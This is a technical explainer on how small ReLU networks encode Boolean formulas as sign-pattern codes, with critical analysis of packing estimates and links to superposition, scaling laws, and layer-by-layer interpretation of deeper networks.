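Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained a network on clauses with a negated variable and traced inputs through it as before. The network output 0.9999 for a True input and 0.0015 for a False one. The totals before the sigmoid were about 9 and −6.5, both far from 0, where the output would be 0.5.

### An AND of ORs

A neuron's bias is a clue to the operation it performs. An AND needs a negative bias, but an OR does not, because ReLU(a + b) is positive whenever either variable is true. In the trained networks, the mean bias was −0.61 for AND and 0.0079 for OR.

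Another experiment reversed the order of the operations and asked for an AND of ORs, such as (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d). It would seem natural for the hidden neurons to compute the ORs and for the output to combine them, but that fails with these soft ORs:

| True variables | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(c + d) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 1 | 1 | True |
| a, b | 2 | 0 | False |
| c, d | 0 | 2 | False |

If the output weights are u and v, the three totals are u + v, 2u and 2v. The first is the average of the other two, so it can't be larger than both, and no cutoff separates the True input from the two False ones.

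The formula can also be written as a negated OR of ANDs:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) = ¬((¬a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬d))

In this form, each hidden neuron detects a failed OR: ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when a and b are both false and 0 otherwise. The output starts at a positive value and is reduced for each failure. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that the trained network solved the problem this way. Because a failed OR has to lower the output, its code should lie on the negative witnesses. Checking only the positive witnesses, as in the eight-AND network, would miss it.

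### Why the clauses share neurons

With 16 neurons, the network could give each of the eight clauses its own neuron, which would compute ReLU(x + y − 1). With no output bias, it would also need a ninth neuron, with a constant positive output and a negative output weight, to make False the default answer. That would leave seven neurons unused. Training still gave the clauses overlapping codes, so the neurons are polysemantic even though there are twice as many of them as clauses.

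Adler, Alistarh and Shavit conjecture that gradient descent is likely to settle on overlapping codes because more local minima have them. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, and gradient descent stops when it reaches one. They argue that there are many more ways to compute the formula with overlapping codes than with separate ones, and so probably many more local minima of the overlapping kind.

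By a rough count, arrangements in which clauses share neurons far outnumber those in which they don't. If each neuron serves at most one of the eight clauses, it has nine options, so 16 neurons have 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, arrangements. If instead each clause has a code of exactly four neurons, there are 1,820 possible codes for each clause and 1,820⁸, or about 10²⁶, arrangements for all eight. All of these involve sharing, because eight codes of four neurons would need 32 neurons to avoid it.

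Many of those arrangements would compute the formula badly, for instance because two clauses have the same code, and an arrangement that works may not be a local minimum. Even a correct count of minima would not be enough to confirm the idea, because gradient descent reaches some minima from far more starting points than others. It could end up in a few of these more often than in a very large number of others combined. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit say that the idea still needs more evidence or a proof.

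A different explanation starts from the random weights a network has before training. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own, an effect they call incidental polysemanticity. By chance, one neuron starts out as the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections.

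They demonstrated the effect in a small network that compresses n features into m neurons and reconstructs them, with only one feature active at a time. Training includes a penalty on the absolute size of the activations. Let Wᵢₖ be the weight of feature i on neuron k, and let ‖Wᵢ‖² be the sum of the squares of all the feature's weights. Leaving aside interference between features and a constant factor, the weight changes at the rate

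(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) Wᵢₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the second shrinks all of them by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. As the network learns to represent the feature, ‖Wᵢ‖² approaches 1 and this cutoff rises, until only one neuron is left. It is most likely to be the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

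Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. In about half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the larger weight eliminates the smaller one. In the other half, the signs are opposite and both features can stay, so the neuron works like the earlier two-feature example, h = f₁ − f₂. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m. For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. Simulations over this range closely matched the formula.

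For eight features and 16 neurons, the same reasoning predicts 8 × 7/(4 × 16), or about 0.9 shared neurons. The eight-AND network shares far more than that. Its neuron 4 has positive weights on the variables of four clauses, whereas in the model of Lecomte et al. two features with weights of the same sign would compete until only one remained on the neuron. The training setups also differ. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit list no penalty on activations, so nothing pushed each clause onto a single neuron. Incidental collisions therefore can't fully explain the sharing in the eight-AND network, although its starting weights may still have influenced which codes it learned.

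The result of Lecomte et al. also depends on no two features ever being active together. If two features that share a neuron were both active, they would cancel, which would create pressure during training to separate them. Their model leaves open how much sharing would remain if features were sometimes active together. In the eight-AND network, several variables are true on every input, and the clauses still share neurons.

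Bebchuk and Shavit provide some evidence for both explanations in related networks with clauses of four variables. In unpruned networks with 32 hidden neurons, 59% of the places that ended up holding part of a code were at most one sign away from the right pattern before training, compared with 39% of all places. The random start therefore influences where codes form but doesn't determine it, because some promising places, mostly on neurons that were already crowded, didn't end up holding part of a code. Networks could also reach similar accuracy with very different sets of codes, as one would expect if there are many good minima.

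If the starting point matters this much, changing it should change how much features share neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) tested this by starting other small networks with biases that were negative on average. Their neurons were about as specialised as those in the best networks trained with a penalty on activations, and the error was lower. A penalty that was too weak left more neurons polysemantic, and one that was too strong hurt performance. This is compatible with Lecomte et al., in whose model a penalty contributes to sharing. A penalty confines each feature to fewer neurons, which reduces sharing overall, but two features confined to the same neuron may stay there. Training the eight-AND network from negative biases would directly test how much its overlapping codes depend on the starting point.

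## Networks given more clauses than they can encode

The eight-AND network had twice as many hidden neurons as clauses. In another experiment, Adler and colleagues kept adding clauses until their networks could no longer learn the formula, and tracked how the codes changed.

Each formula was an OR of random four-variable clauses over 32 variables. The hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the number of clauses ran from 2 to 64. For each combination, networks were trained on ten random formulas, with 20,000 examples per formula and at most 100 passes through them. Half of the examples were True, and these satisfied one clause and had up to two more true variables. In the False examples, only three of the four variables of some clause were true. Every example had between four and six true variables, so a network could not tell True from False just by counting true variables.

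In most runs, a fixed matrix mixed the 32 inputs before they reached the hidden layer. Adler and colleagues undid this mixing before counting signs. Runs without the mixing gave similar counts.

At all three widths, training error began to build up when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. Computation in superposition would begin only beyond that point, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assume superposition here, "nor do we really achieve it". They add that networks trained on two-variable clauses can handle many more clauses, but give no figures.

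### What each sign pattern does

A neuron's four weights on a clause can have five combinations of signs, from four positive (4P) to four negative (4N). Some of these occur by chance. To distinguish them from codes, Adler and colleagues also counted the combinations in random matrices with the same number of positive witnesses and the same share of positive weights as the trained networks. The second column below assumes that both signs are equally likely.

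| Pattern | Chance per neuron | On positive witnesses | On negative witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4P | 1/16 | Far above chance with few clauses, still above it at 64 | Below chance |
| 4N | 1/16 | Above chance with few clauses, at chance from about 30 | Below chance |
| 3P1N | 4/16 | Below chance with few clauses, slightly above with many | Below chance |
| 3N1P | 4/16 | Below chance with few clauses, slightly above with many | The strongest pattern with few clauses |
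| 2P2N | 6/16 | Below chance throughout | The dominant pattern with many clauses |

On positive witnesses, the 4P pattern is the code. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 of these patterns. Chance would have given about two per clause, since about half the neurons were positive witnesses.

The 4N pattern keeps a positive witness from responding to a mixture of variables from different clauses. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 on the four variables of clause A and −1 on the four of clause B. If two variables from each clause are true, their weights add up to 0. If all eight weights were 1, the same four true variables would give 4, the same as a satisfied clause.

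Negative witnesses have to detect near misses. Adler and colleagues give an example of 3N1P with weights 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1:

| True variables in the clause | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| The first and two others | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| The last three only | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |

The neuron does not activate when the clause holds, and it detects three of the four possible near misses. Detecting the fourth requires another neuron with its positive weight on a different variable. A 2P2N neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias detects only two of the four, but it doesn't need a positive bias. This fits the finding that negative witnesses relied less on positive biases as 2P2N became more common. 2P2N is also the most likely pattern in a random matrix, so its spread may partly mean that training was having less effect on the weights for each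 clause.

The biases of the positive witnesses changed too. With few clauses, nearly all of them had the negative bias that an AND requires. That share began to fall at around 15 to 20 clauses, whatever the width of the network. Adler and colleagues suspect that the one negative weight in a 3P1N pattern served the same function as the bias. A single neuron with weights of 1 and −1 does this badly, because it receives 2 when the clause is satisfied and 3 when only the negatively weighted variable is false, so several such neurons would have to work together. The change in biases can't explain when the error starts, because the biases began to change at the same number of clauses in all three networks, but the error didn't start at the same number.

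The best evidence that these patterns reflect the formula comes from networks trained on clauses with one negated variable. In those networks, 4P stayed near its chance level, but 3P1N with the negative weight on the negated variable rose above chance. Its count fell as the number of clauses grew, much as the 4P count had before.

### Codes form before the network is accurate

Adler and colleagues also counted patterns during training, in networks with 32 neurons and four clauses. At the start, every pattern was about as common as expected by chance. On the positive witnesses, 4P rose sharply in frequency within the first pass through the data and stopped rising after the second, while the other patterns became less common.

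The reported error at that stage is still about 55%. Random guessing would be wrong only half the time on these balanced data, so the figure is probably the training loss rather than the share of wrong answers. The error disappeared later, when 3N1P replaced much of the 2P2N on the negative witnesses.

The near misses in the training data help explain this order. A 4P neuron is usually only a soft AND, so it responds to near misses as well as satisfied clauses. The network then needs its negative witnesses to tell the two apart, so having many 4P codes doesn't by itself make it accurate.

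### How many codes fit

As clauses were added, the number of 4P patterns per clause fell. At all three widths, the error began at about the point where this number dropped below a threshold of between 1.5 and 2. Adler and colleagues explain the decline by a shortage of room in the weight matrix. For j hidden neurons, l variables and k clauses, their estimate runs as follows:

1. About half the neurons, j/2, are positive witnesses.
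2. Each has positive weights on about half the variables, l/2. If it had positive weights on all of them, it could not distinguish four variables of one clause from four variables of different clauses.
3. The positive witnesses therefore have about jl/4 positive weights in total.
4. Each 4P pattern uses four of these, which leaves room for jl/16 patterns.
5. Divided among k clauses, this gives jl/(16k) patterns per clause.

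For 32 neurons, 32 variables and 32 clauses, the estimate is 32 × 32/(16 × 32) = 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly two. With 64 clauses the estimate is 1, and Adler and colleagues say the measured count reached 1 but did not go much higher. They conclude that the networks achieved the maximum packing.

Setting the estimate equal to 2 also gives the point where the error should begin, k = jl/32. This reduces to k = j only because there were 32 variables. With 64 variables, the error should begin at two clauses per neuron. Adler and colleagues kept the number of variables fixed, so the error beginning at one clause per neuron could be a coincidence of the setup.

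### The estimate compared with chance

Adler and colleagues did not compare their estimate with their random baseline. The comparison takes only a little arithmetic, and the numbers in the next table are calculated from their setup, not reported by them. If every sign is decided by a coin toss, a positive witness has a 4P pattern on a given clause with probability 1/16. With j/2 positive witnesses, each clause gets j/32 such patterns on average, however many clauses there are. For 32 neurons and 32 variables:

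| Clauses | Estimated maximum per clause | Random matrix, per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two columns meet at k = 2l, and beyond that the supposed maximum is lower than what coin tosses produce.

The estimate goes wrong at step 4, where each positive weight counts towards only one clause. The 64 clauses each contain four of the 32 variables, so a variable belongs to eight clauses on average, and one positive weight can be part of eight 4P patterns. Adler and colleagues mention this overlap but treat it as small because the clauses are random. Any two clauses share only half a variable on average, but the overlap adds up over 64 clauses.

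Trained networks also exceeded the estimate in another experiment, which kept the number of clauses at 64 and widened the hidden layer to as many as 128 neurons. At 128 neurons, the estimate and the coin-toss count are both 4. The trained networks had almost 1.7 times as many 4P patterns as random matrices, or about 6.8 per clause. In the smallest networks, the ratio was about 2. These ratios are hard to reconcile with the statement that networks with 64 clauses barely exceeded the estimate, since the estimate equals the coin-toss count at every width for that number of clauses. The networks in the widening experiment trained for half as many passes, but it isn't obvious why that would produce more codes.

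So jl/(16k) is a fair estimate of the available room when clauses share no variables, which with 32 variables means at most eight clauses, but it is not a limit on how many codes a network can hold. Its agreement with the measurements at 32 and 64 clauses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured count falls towards chance as clauses are added, and the estimate crosses the chance level at 64 clauses, where the experiment stopped. A run with 128 clauses would distinguish the estimate from chance, because the estimate would then be half the chance level.

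The threshold of 1.5 to 2 patterns has a similar problem. A random matrix has about two 4P patterns per clause at 64 neurons and four at 128, where fewer than 2% of clauses have none. Yet a random network computes nothing useful, so a fixed number of patterns can't mark the point of failure at every width. The excess over chance is a better measure, although it also ignores the size of the weights.

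### Do lost codes cause the error?

Adler and colleagues think that missing codes cause the training error. The number of clauses without any 4P pattern rose closely in step with the error, though networks tolerated a few such clauses. Overlap between codes showed no sign of causing it. Adler and colleagues also say that a network has no "Plan B" once it can no longer fit enough codes.

This evidence all comes from comparing networks given different numbers of clauses, and adding clauses changes several things at once. Each clause gets fewer 4P patterns, but the 4N patterns also become indistinguishable from chance, and the negative witnesses switch from 3N1P to 2P2N. A formula that was too hard for some other reason would also leave a network with poorly formed codes. Raw information capacity is unlikely to be the limit, since specifying 64 clauses takes only about 670 bits and a 32-neuron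 network has 1,089 weights and biases.

A first test would compare clauses within a single network. If missing codes cause the errors, the network should mostly fail on True inputs that satisfy a clause without a code and do well on the other clauses. Adler and colleagues report totals for each network, which can't show whether this happens.

A stronger test would supply the codes. An experimenter could choose the signs of the first-layer weights for 64 clauses so that every clause had several 4P patterns above chance, hold those signs fixed, and let training adjust only the sizes of the weights. If the error went away, the cause would be gradient descent's failure to find the codes, whereas if it stayed, something other than missing codes would be causing it. The experimenter could also remove codes from chosen clauses and compare the effect with that of equally large changes elsewhere,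 but every weight serves several clauses, so the removal would affect other clauses too. Experiments that prune and widen networks with known codes come closer to this kind of evidence.

### From Boolean formulas to scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's loss, its average error on the training task, falls as the model gets larger. Adler and colleagues offer their counts of codes as a mechanical explanation for such a law. With 64 clauses, wider networks had more codes and less error. Chance accounts for part of the increase in codes, because the number of chance patterns grows in proportion to width. The excess over chance also grew, to about 2.8 patterns per clause at 128 neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that code ratios in small models might help predict the performance of larger ones, but they don't give a formula for the loss.

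Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, do derive one from the geometry of stored features. Their toy model, much like those of Elhage and colleagues, compresses n features into m dimensions and reconstructs them, with some features more frequent than others. Liu and colleagues controlled how many features the model represented by changing a training term that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

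In weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features, so it depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and a model of width m represents about m features, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

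In strong superposition, the model represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. As the formula of Borobia and colleagues suggests, the average squared overlap between feature directions falls as 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The loss fell as a power of the width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. The rule fails when frequencies are very uneven, above about α = 1.5. Rare features crowded into the remaining space then account for most of the loss, and the exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1).

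They then studied four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted how the loss falls with width, after allowing for a part that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself, and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to 1, but slightly below it.

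Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis measured only the final matrix. They regard the match as a reason to test whether interference predicts the loss when width or feature statistics change. The exponent alone can't establish that interference explains the loss, because other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues mention one in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, but they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than the task requires.

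### Lost features and interfering features

Adler and colleagues attribute the error in the Boolean networks to clauses that have no code. In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the error comes instead from other features that are active at the same time.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found both situations in one toy model. They trained it on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow models, some features had clear directions and the rest had almost none. As the width m increased, more features gained clear directions, until all of them had one. The loss depended only weakly on width before that point and fell roughly as 1/m after it. Even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions.

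In their explanation, ignoring a feature adds a fixed error, while representing it adds error from interference, which shrinks as width increases. Below a critical width, ignoring some features gives a lower total error. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features.

This resembles what happens to the clauses that lose their codes. Here, though, interference makes features disappear, whereas Adler and colleagues saw no sign that overlapping codes caused the failure. The estimate jl/(16k) doesn't depend on how many variables are true on an input, so varying that number in the Boolean networks could distinguish the two explanations. Error should begin at fewer clauses when more variables are true if interference matters, but at the same number of clauses if the network simply runs out of room. The toy models only reconstruct their inputs, so their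 exact critical width may not carry over to a network that computes ANDs.

For language models, the interference account predicts that each doubling of width roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on width, and that errors are spread over many features. The coding account predicts that errors concentrate on features without codes, so the gain from a larger model depends on how common the newly coded features are. Adler and colleagues don't apply their packing estimate to language models, but taken at face value, it implies that doubling both the inputs and the neurons of a layer would make room for four times as many features. With α = 1.2, that would remove about 24% of the loss from missing features, compared with half in the interference account. Nobody has yet identified the clauses of a language model or counted their codes, so only the interference account has produced a number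 that one can check against real models.

Neither account covers depth. Liu and colleagues expect processing by successive layers to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width. They also argue that training that encourages superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 152 combinations of depth and width in language models of up to 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count. The parameter count is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so the best width would grow only as the 0.27 power, and a model with ten times the parameters would be less than twice as wide. The models were small and the fit is descriptive, but if it holds for larger models, a law about width alone would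 account for only part of the benefit of size.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) applies the superposition bottleneck to training time instead of width. In its linear model, the rate of learning depends on the statistics of the data when there is no superposition. Superposition mixes the features, which makes the model learn them collectively. Liu and colleagues had left the question of training time open because the answer depends on how the angles between features change during training, and their argument covers only the finished model.

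## Pattern detection, added embeddings and several outputs

Labelled inputs, random clauses and a single output all make codes easier to read. A layer in the middle of a large network has none of these advantages. Adler and colleagues relaxed these conditions in separate experiments, in which they trained a network to find a pattern anywhere in a row of bits, put a mixing matrix in front of the hidden layer, and added more outputs.

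### Four ones in a row

The pattern network has 128 inputs, each 0 or 1, and 128 hidden neurons. Its task is to detect four consecutive ones. One can write the task as a formula of the familiar kind:

(x₀ ∧ x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅) ∨ …

A run of four can start at 125 positions, so there are 125 clauses, almost one per neuron. Neighbouring clauses share three of their four variables, and a neuron can take advantage of this. Suppose neuron A has weight 1 on inputs 3 to 8, neuron B has weight 1 on inputs 5 to 10, and both have a bias of −3:

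| True inputs | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, B fires even though there is no run of four. If exactly four inputs are true, A and B both fire only when those are inputs 5 to 8, so together they form a code for position 5. A also belongs to the codes for positions 3 and 4, and B to those for 6 and 7. Their twelve positive weights therefore provide six 4P patterns, which would take 24 positive weights without shared variables.

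Adler and colleagues extracted a code for each position from the trained weights. Each position had an average of 12.77 coding neurons, and codes overlapped by an average of 2.35 neurons. If coding neurons are positive witnesses with a 4P pattern on the position's four inputs, random signs would produce about four per position. The packing estimate from the experiments with random clauses, jl/(16k), gives about eight. The measured count of 12.77 is higher than both, which makes sense here because neighbouring clauses can share positive weights.

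The overlap is about what one would expect by chance. Random codes of this size would share 1.27 neurons on average if drawn from the whole layer, and 2.55 if drawn from only half of it, which would be the case if about half the neurons were positive witnesses.

To test whether the codes explain the network's answers, Adler and colleagues used them as a decoder. The decoder measures how active a position's coding neurons are and reports the pattern if the activity passes a threshold. The threshold includes a factor of 1.9, which they set by hand.

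| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.71% | 1.65% |
| Decoder built from the codes | 6.82% | 7.66% |

By the stricter standard of an exact match, the decoder succeeded 82.63% of the time.

The decoder captures much of what the network does, but it produces almost ten times as many false positives and nearly five times as many false negatives. This is partly because it uses only the coding neurons, which make up about a tenth of the layer and supply 63.93% of the signal. If negative witnesses reject near misses here, as they did in the networks with random clauses, a decoder without them should produce more false positives.

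The hand-set factor is a fairly minor problem. Raising it would reduce false positives but add false negatives, so neither rate means much alone, but adjusting one number could hardly make the decoder this accurate if the codes were meaningless. A more useful check would be to run the decoder with random sets of 13 positive witnesses in place of the codes, which would show how much of its accuracy depends on having the right neurons.

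### Reading codes through an embedding

In the pattern network, each column of the weight matrix still belongs to a known input. To imitate the mixed inputs of a middle layer, Adler and colleagues used an embedding, a mixing matrix C₀ of the kind that most of their random-clause networks had. The hidden layer then computes

ReLU(W₁C₀x + b)

where x holds the variables and W₁ holds the trained weights. Multiplying the two matrices gives C₁ = W₁C₀, whose entries are each neuron's weights on the original variables.

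A small made-up case shows how the mixing hides the codes. Let the clauses be a ∧ b and c ∧ d, and let the embedding produce four numbers:

- y₁ = a − b + c
- y₂ = a + 2c − d
- y₃ = −a + 2b + c
- y₄ = a − b

| Neuron | Weights on y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ (row of W₁) | Weights on a, b, c, d (row of W₁C₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4, 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, −1, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

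For neuron 1, −4y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + 5y₄ equals a + b − c − d. The middle column does not show that a and b belong together. In the last column, neuron 1 has equal positive weights on a and b, both clauses use neuron 2, and neuron 3 has the mixed signs typical of a negative witness.

Adler and colleagues used two kinds of fixed embedding, random matrices and Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1s and −1s, and its rows are at right angles to each other. Bebchuk and Shavit added a third kind, an embedding that the network learns along with its other weights. In one of their networks, which was 97.8% accurate, they could see no structure in W₁ or C₀. The usual 4P and 3N1P patterns appeared only in the product C₁.

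This is less surprising than it looks in the pictures, because there is no ReLU between the embedding and the hidden layer. The two matrices therefore act as one, and C₁ is the first-layer matrix of an equivalent network without an embedding. The experiment tests whether training still finds the codes when it can only adjust them indirectly.

For a Hadamard embedding and plain gradient descent, we can nearly answer that question in advance with algebra. If G is the change that a training step would make to C₁ directly, the step changes W₁ by GC₀ᵀ, where C₀ᵀ is C₀ with its rows and columns swapped. This changes C₁ by GC₀ᵀC₀. For a Hadamard matrix of size n, C₀ᵀC₀ is n times the identity matrix, so C₁ moves in the same direction as it would without the embedding, but n times as far. A smaller learning rate would cancel the difference.

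A random embedding is a stricter test because it makes some combinations of variables quicker to learn than others. The equivalence also does not hold under Adam, the training method Bebchuk and Shavit used, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

These tests are all easier than a real middle layer in one respect, because Bebchuk and Shavit deliberately kept the embedding square. It has as many outputs as inputs, so it mixes the features without compressing them. In a layer with superposition, the compression can rule out some codes. In the two-feature example at the start, the layer stored only h = f₁ − f₂. A neuron with weight w on h has weight w on f₁ and −w on f₂. These weights can't both be positive, so no neuron that takes h as input can compute f₁ ∧ f₂.

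Wider layers leave more room, and the hand-built design from 2024 shows that suitable codes can exist for compressed inputs. But a square embedding can't show whether training finds them.

### Several outputs

A middle layer also produces many outputs. With a single output, the sign of a neuron's output weight is enough to classify the neuron as a positive or negative witness. With two outputs, the same neuron can be a positive witness for one and a negative witness for the other, so there are four possible combinations of signs. Three outputs give eight combinations, and four give 16.

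These combinations constrain which neurons a code can use. Suppose a clause should make only the first output True. A neuron with output weights 1 and 1 raises both outputs. Adding a second coding neuron with output weights 1 and −1 cancels the effect on the second output and doubles the effect on the first. A clause therefore needs coding neurons with a suitable mix of output signs. In a layer of 32 neurons with evenly distributed signs, each sign combination would have eight neurons if there were two outputs, but only two neurons if there were four outputs.

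Adler and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four outputs. Test accuracy was 97.30% with two outputs, 95.05% with three and only about two thirds with four.

The jump resembles the failure of the single-output networks given too many clauses. It could be due to a shortage of neurons with the right output signs or, if each output has its own clauses, to the larger number of clauses. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by dividing a fixed number of clauses among more and more outputs. If the error still rose at four outputs, the number of clauses could not be the reason.

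### A proposal for deep networks

To extend the method to deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose writing each weight matrix as a product, W = CD. The matrix D separates the incoming activations into features, and C connects those features to the codes for the next set of features. The hand-built design from 2024, which merges its decoding and encoding matrices, has this form. A network with a square embedding also has this form, where D is the inverse of C₀ and C is C₁.

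An analyst would recover the factors one layer at a time:

1. The first layer's inputs have labels, so no separation is necessary. D is the identity matrix, and the analyst reads the codes directly from W₁.
2. The codes show which neurons carry each feature that the first layer computes. From them, the analyst constructs the matrix D for the second layer.
3. With D known, the analyst solves W₂ = CD for C and reads the codes for the second layer's features.
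4. The second layer's codes provide the D for the third layer, and so on.

Step 2 has no algorithm. In the hand-built design, D averages the outputs over each code, which works because every coding neuron outputs either 0 or 1. But trained neurons compute soft ANDs of different strengths, and the negative witnesses carry part of the information. The decoder for the pattern network, which is roughly what a simple D would look like, was wrong about 7% of the time. In a deep network, such errors would interfere with reading the next layer's codes and could build up from layer to layer.

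### One matrix, many factorisations

An analyst can't avoid step 2 by looking for C and D in the weights of a single layer. For any invertible matrix M,

W = CD = (CM)(M⁻¹D)

so CM and M⁻¹D are just as valid a pair as C and D. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 neurons, M contains 16,384 freely chosen numbers, as many as W itself. Unless something restricts C or D, the equation says nothing about which features the network uses.

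The alternatives can lead to quite different explanations. Suppose a layer receives two activations, h₁ and h₂. Neuron 1 computes h₂ and neuron 2 computes 2h₁ − h₂, before biases and ReLU. Here are two ways to factor the weights:

| Features that D separates | Weights of neuron 1 on the features | Weights of neuron 2 on the features |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0, 1 | 2, −1 |
| f₁ = h₁ and f₂ = h₂ − h₁ | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

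In the first row, neuron 1 just passes on one feature. In the second, neuron 1 has the matching positive weights of an AND, and neuron 2 detects when f₁ is present without f₂, as a negative witness would. Both rows reproduce the same weights exactly.

If the true features are always 0 or 1, a large enough sample of activations would show which reading is wrong. If h₁ and h₂ are the features, the layer below can output h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which is impossible in the second reading because f₂ would have to be −1. If f₁ and f₂ are the features and both are active, the layer below outputs h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, which is impossible in the first reading.

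*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more general constraint of this kind. It uses sparse coding to disentangle features in superposition, which fits the same kind of sparse sum as a sparse autoencoder. Sparse coding needs a sample of activations, whereas in the layer-by-layer proposal the constraint on D would come from the codes in the layer below.

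Even if D is known, C may not be unique. When features outnumber neurons, each row of C has more entries than the corresponding row of W, so there are more unknowns than equations. The hand-made network with four neurons and six ANDs is a convenient example. Let D estimate each AND by averaging its two coding neurons, and suppose a neuron in the next layer has weight 1 on all four. Three different rows of C produce these weights:

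| ANDs with weight 2 | Their codes |
|---|---|
| a ∧ a′ and f ∧ f′ | 1, 2 and 3, 4 |
| b ∧ b′ and e ∧ e′ | 1, 3 and 2, 4 |
| c ∧ c′ and d ∧ d′ | 1, 4 and 2, 3 |

Choosing the sparsest explanation doesn't help, because each of these uses two ANDs. Multiplying the neuron's weights by the matrix of codes, as in the embedding experiments, gives a single answer, a weight of 2 on each of the six ANDs. That is how much each AND adds when it is the only one that holds. The answer doesn't identify one pair as the neuron's intended inputs, but this network has no such pair, because any of the three activates all four neurons equally when both its ANDs hold. No later layer could tell the pairs apart. In a larger network, codes spread over more neurons could distinguish such pairs, but a single neuron's row of weights might still fit several explanations.

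### Cryptography and sparse autoencoders

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no algorithm for finding D, and they compare this to early public-key cryptography. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea of a public-key cipher in 1976 without having a working one, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented one the following year. The comparison is a fair defence of publishing a framework before all its parts exist, but it isn't evidence that the missing part can be found. The problems also differ, because Diffie and Hellman needed a function that outsiders couldn't easily reverse, whereas an interpreter of neural networks needs to reverse what training has mixed together.

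Their more practical suggestion is to take D from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations between two layers. Like D, its encoder should turn activations into feature values, and its decoder turns those values back into activations. Bebchuk and Shavit make the same connection, noting that C₀ would then correspond to the decoder matrix. An analyst could multiply the next layer's weights by the decoder and look for sign patterns in the result.

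Sparse autoencoders suit this purpose in that, in the usual designs, feature values are never negative, so a feature can't be confused with its opposite. The scale of each feature is still arbitrary, but multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change any signs.

A small error in a feature's direction can change them, however. In the embedding example, the variable a has the direction (1, 1, −1, 1), which is its column in C₀. Suppose an autoencoder found (1.5, 1, −1, 1) instead. The cosine between the two directions is 0.98, and most researchers would be pleased with such a close match. Yet neuron 1's weight on a would come out as

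(−4 × 1.5) + (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (5 × 1) = −1

when the correct value is 1. The analyst would conclude that a and b have opposite signs on neuron 1 and would miss the code. The error matters so much because neuron 1 has large weights that mostly cancel, and a Hadamard embedding would be more forgiving. Still, a high average similarity between learned and true directions would not guarantee that the signs are right. The known faults of sparse autoencoders, such as splitting one feature into several, would carry over to the codes as well.

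Using an autoencoder would also remove one of the method's main advantages, because every layer after the first would need recorded activations and an extra trained network.

### Second hidden layers since 2025

The follow-up studies published by October 2026 still read codes only in networks with one hidden layer. Kodama and colleagues describe the framework as designed for two-layer networks, counting the output as a layer, and leave larger models to future work. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a five-layer network to classify images, but they used it to study the effect of adding neurons and did not decode it layer by layer. They read sign patterns only in their Boolean networks.

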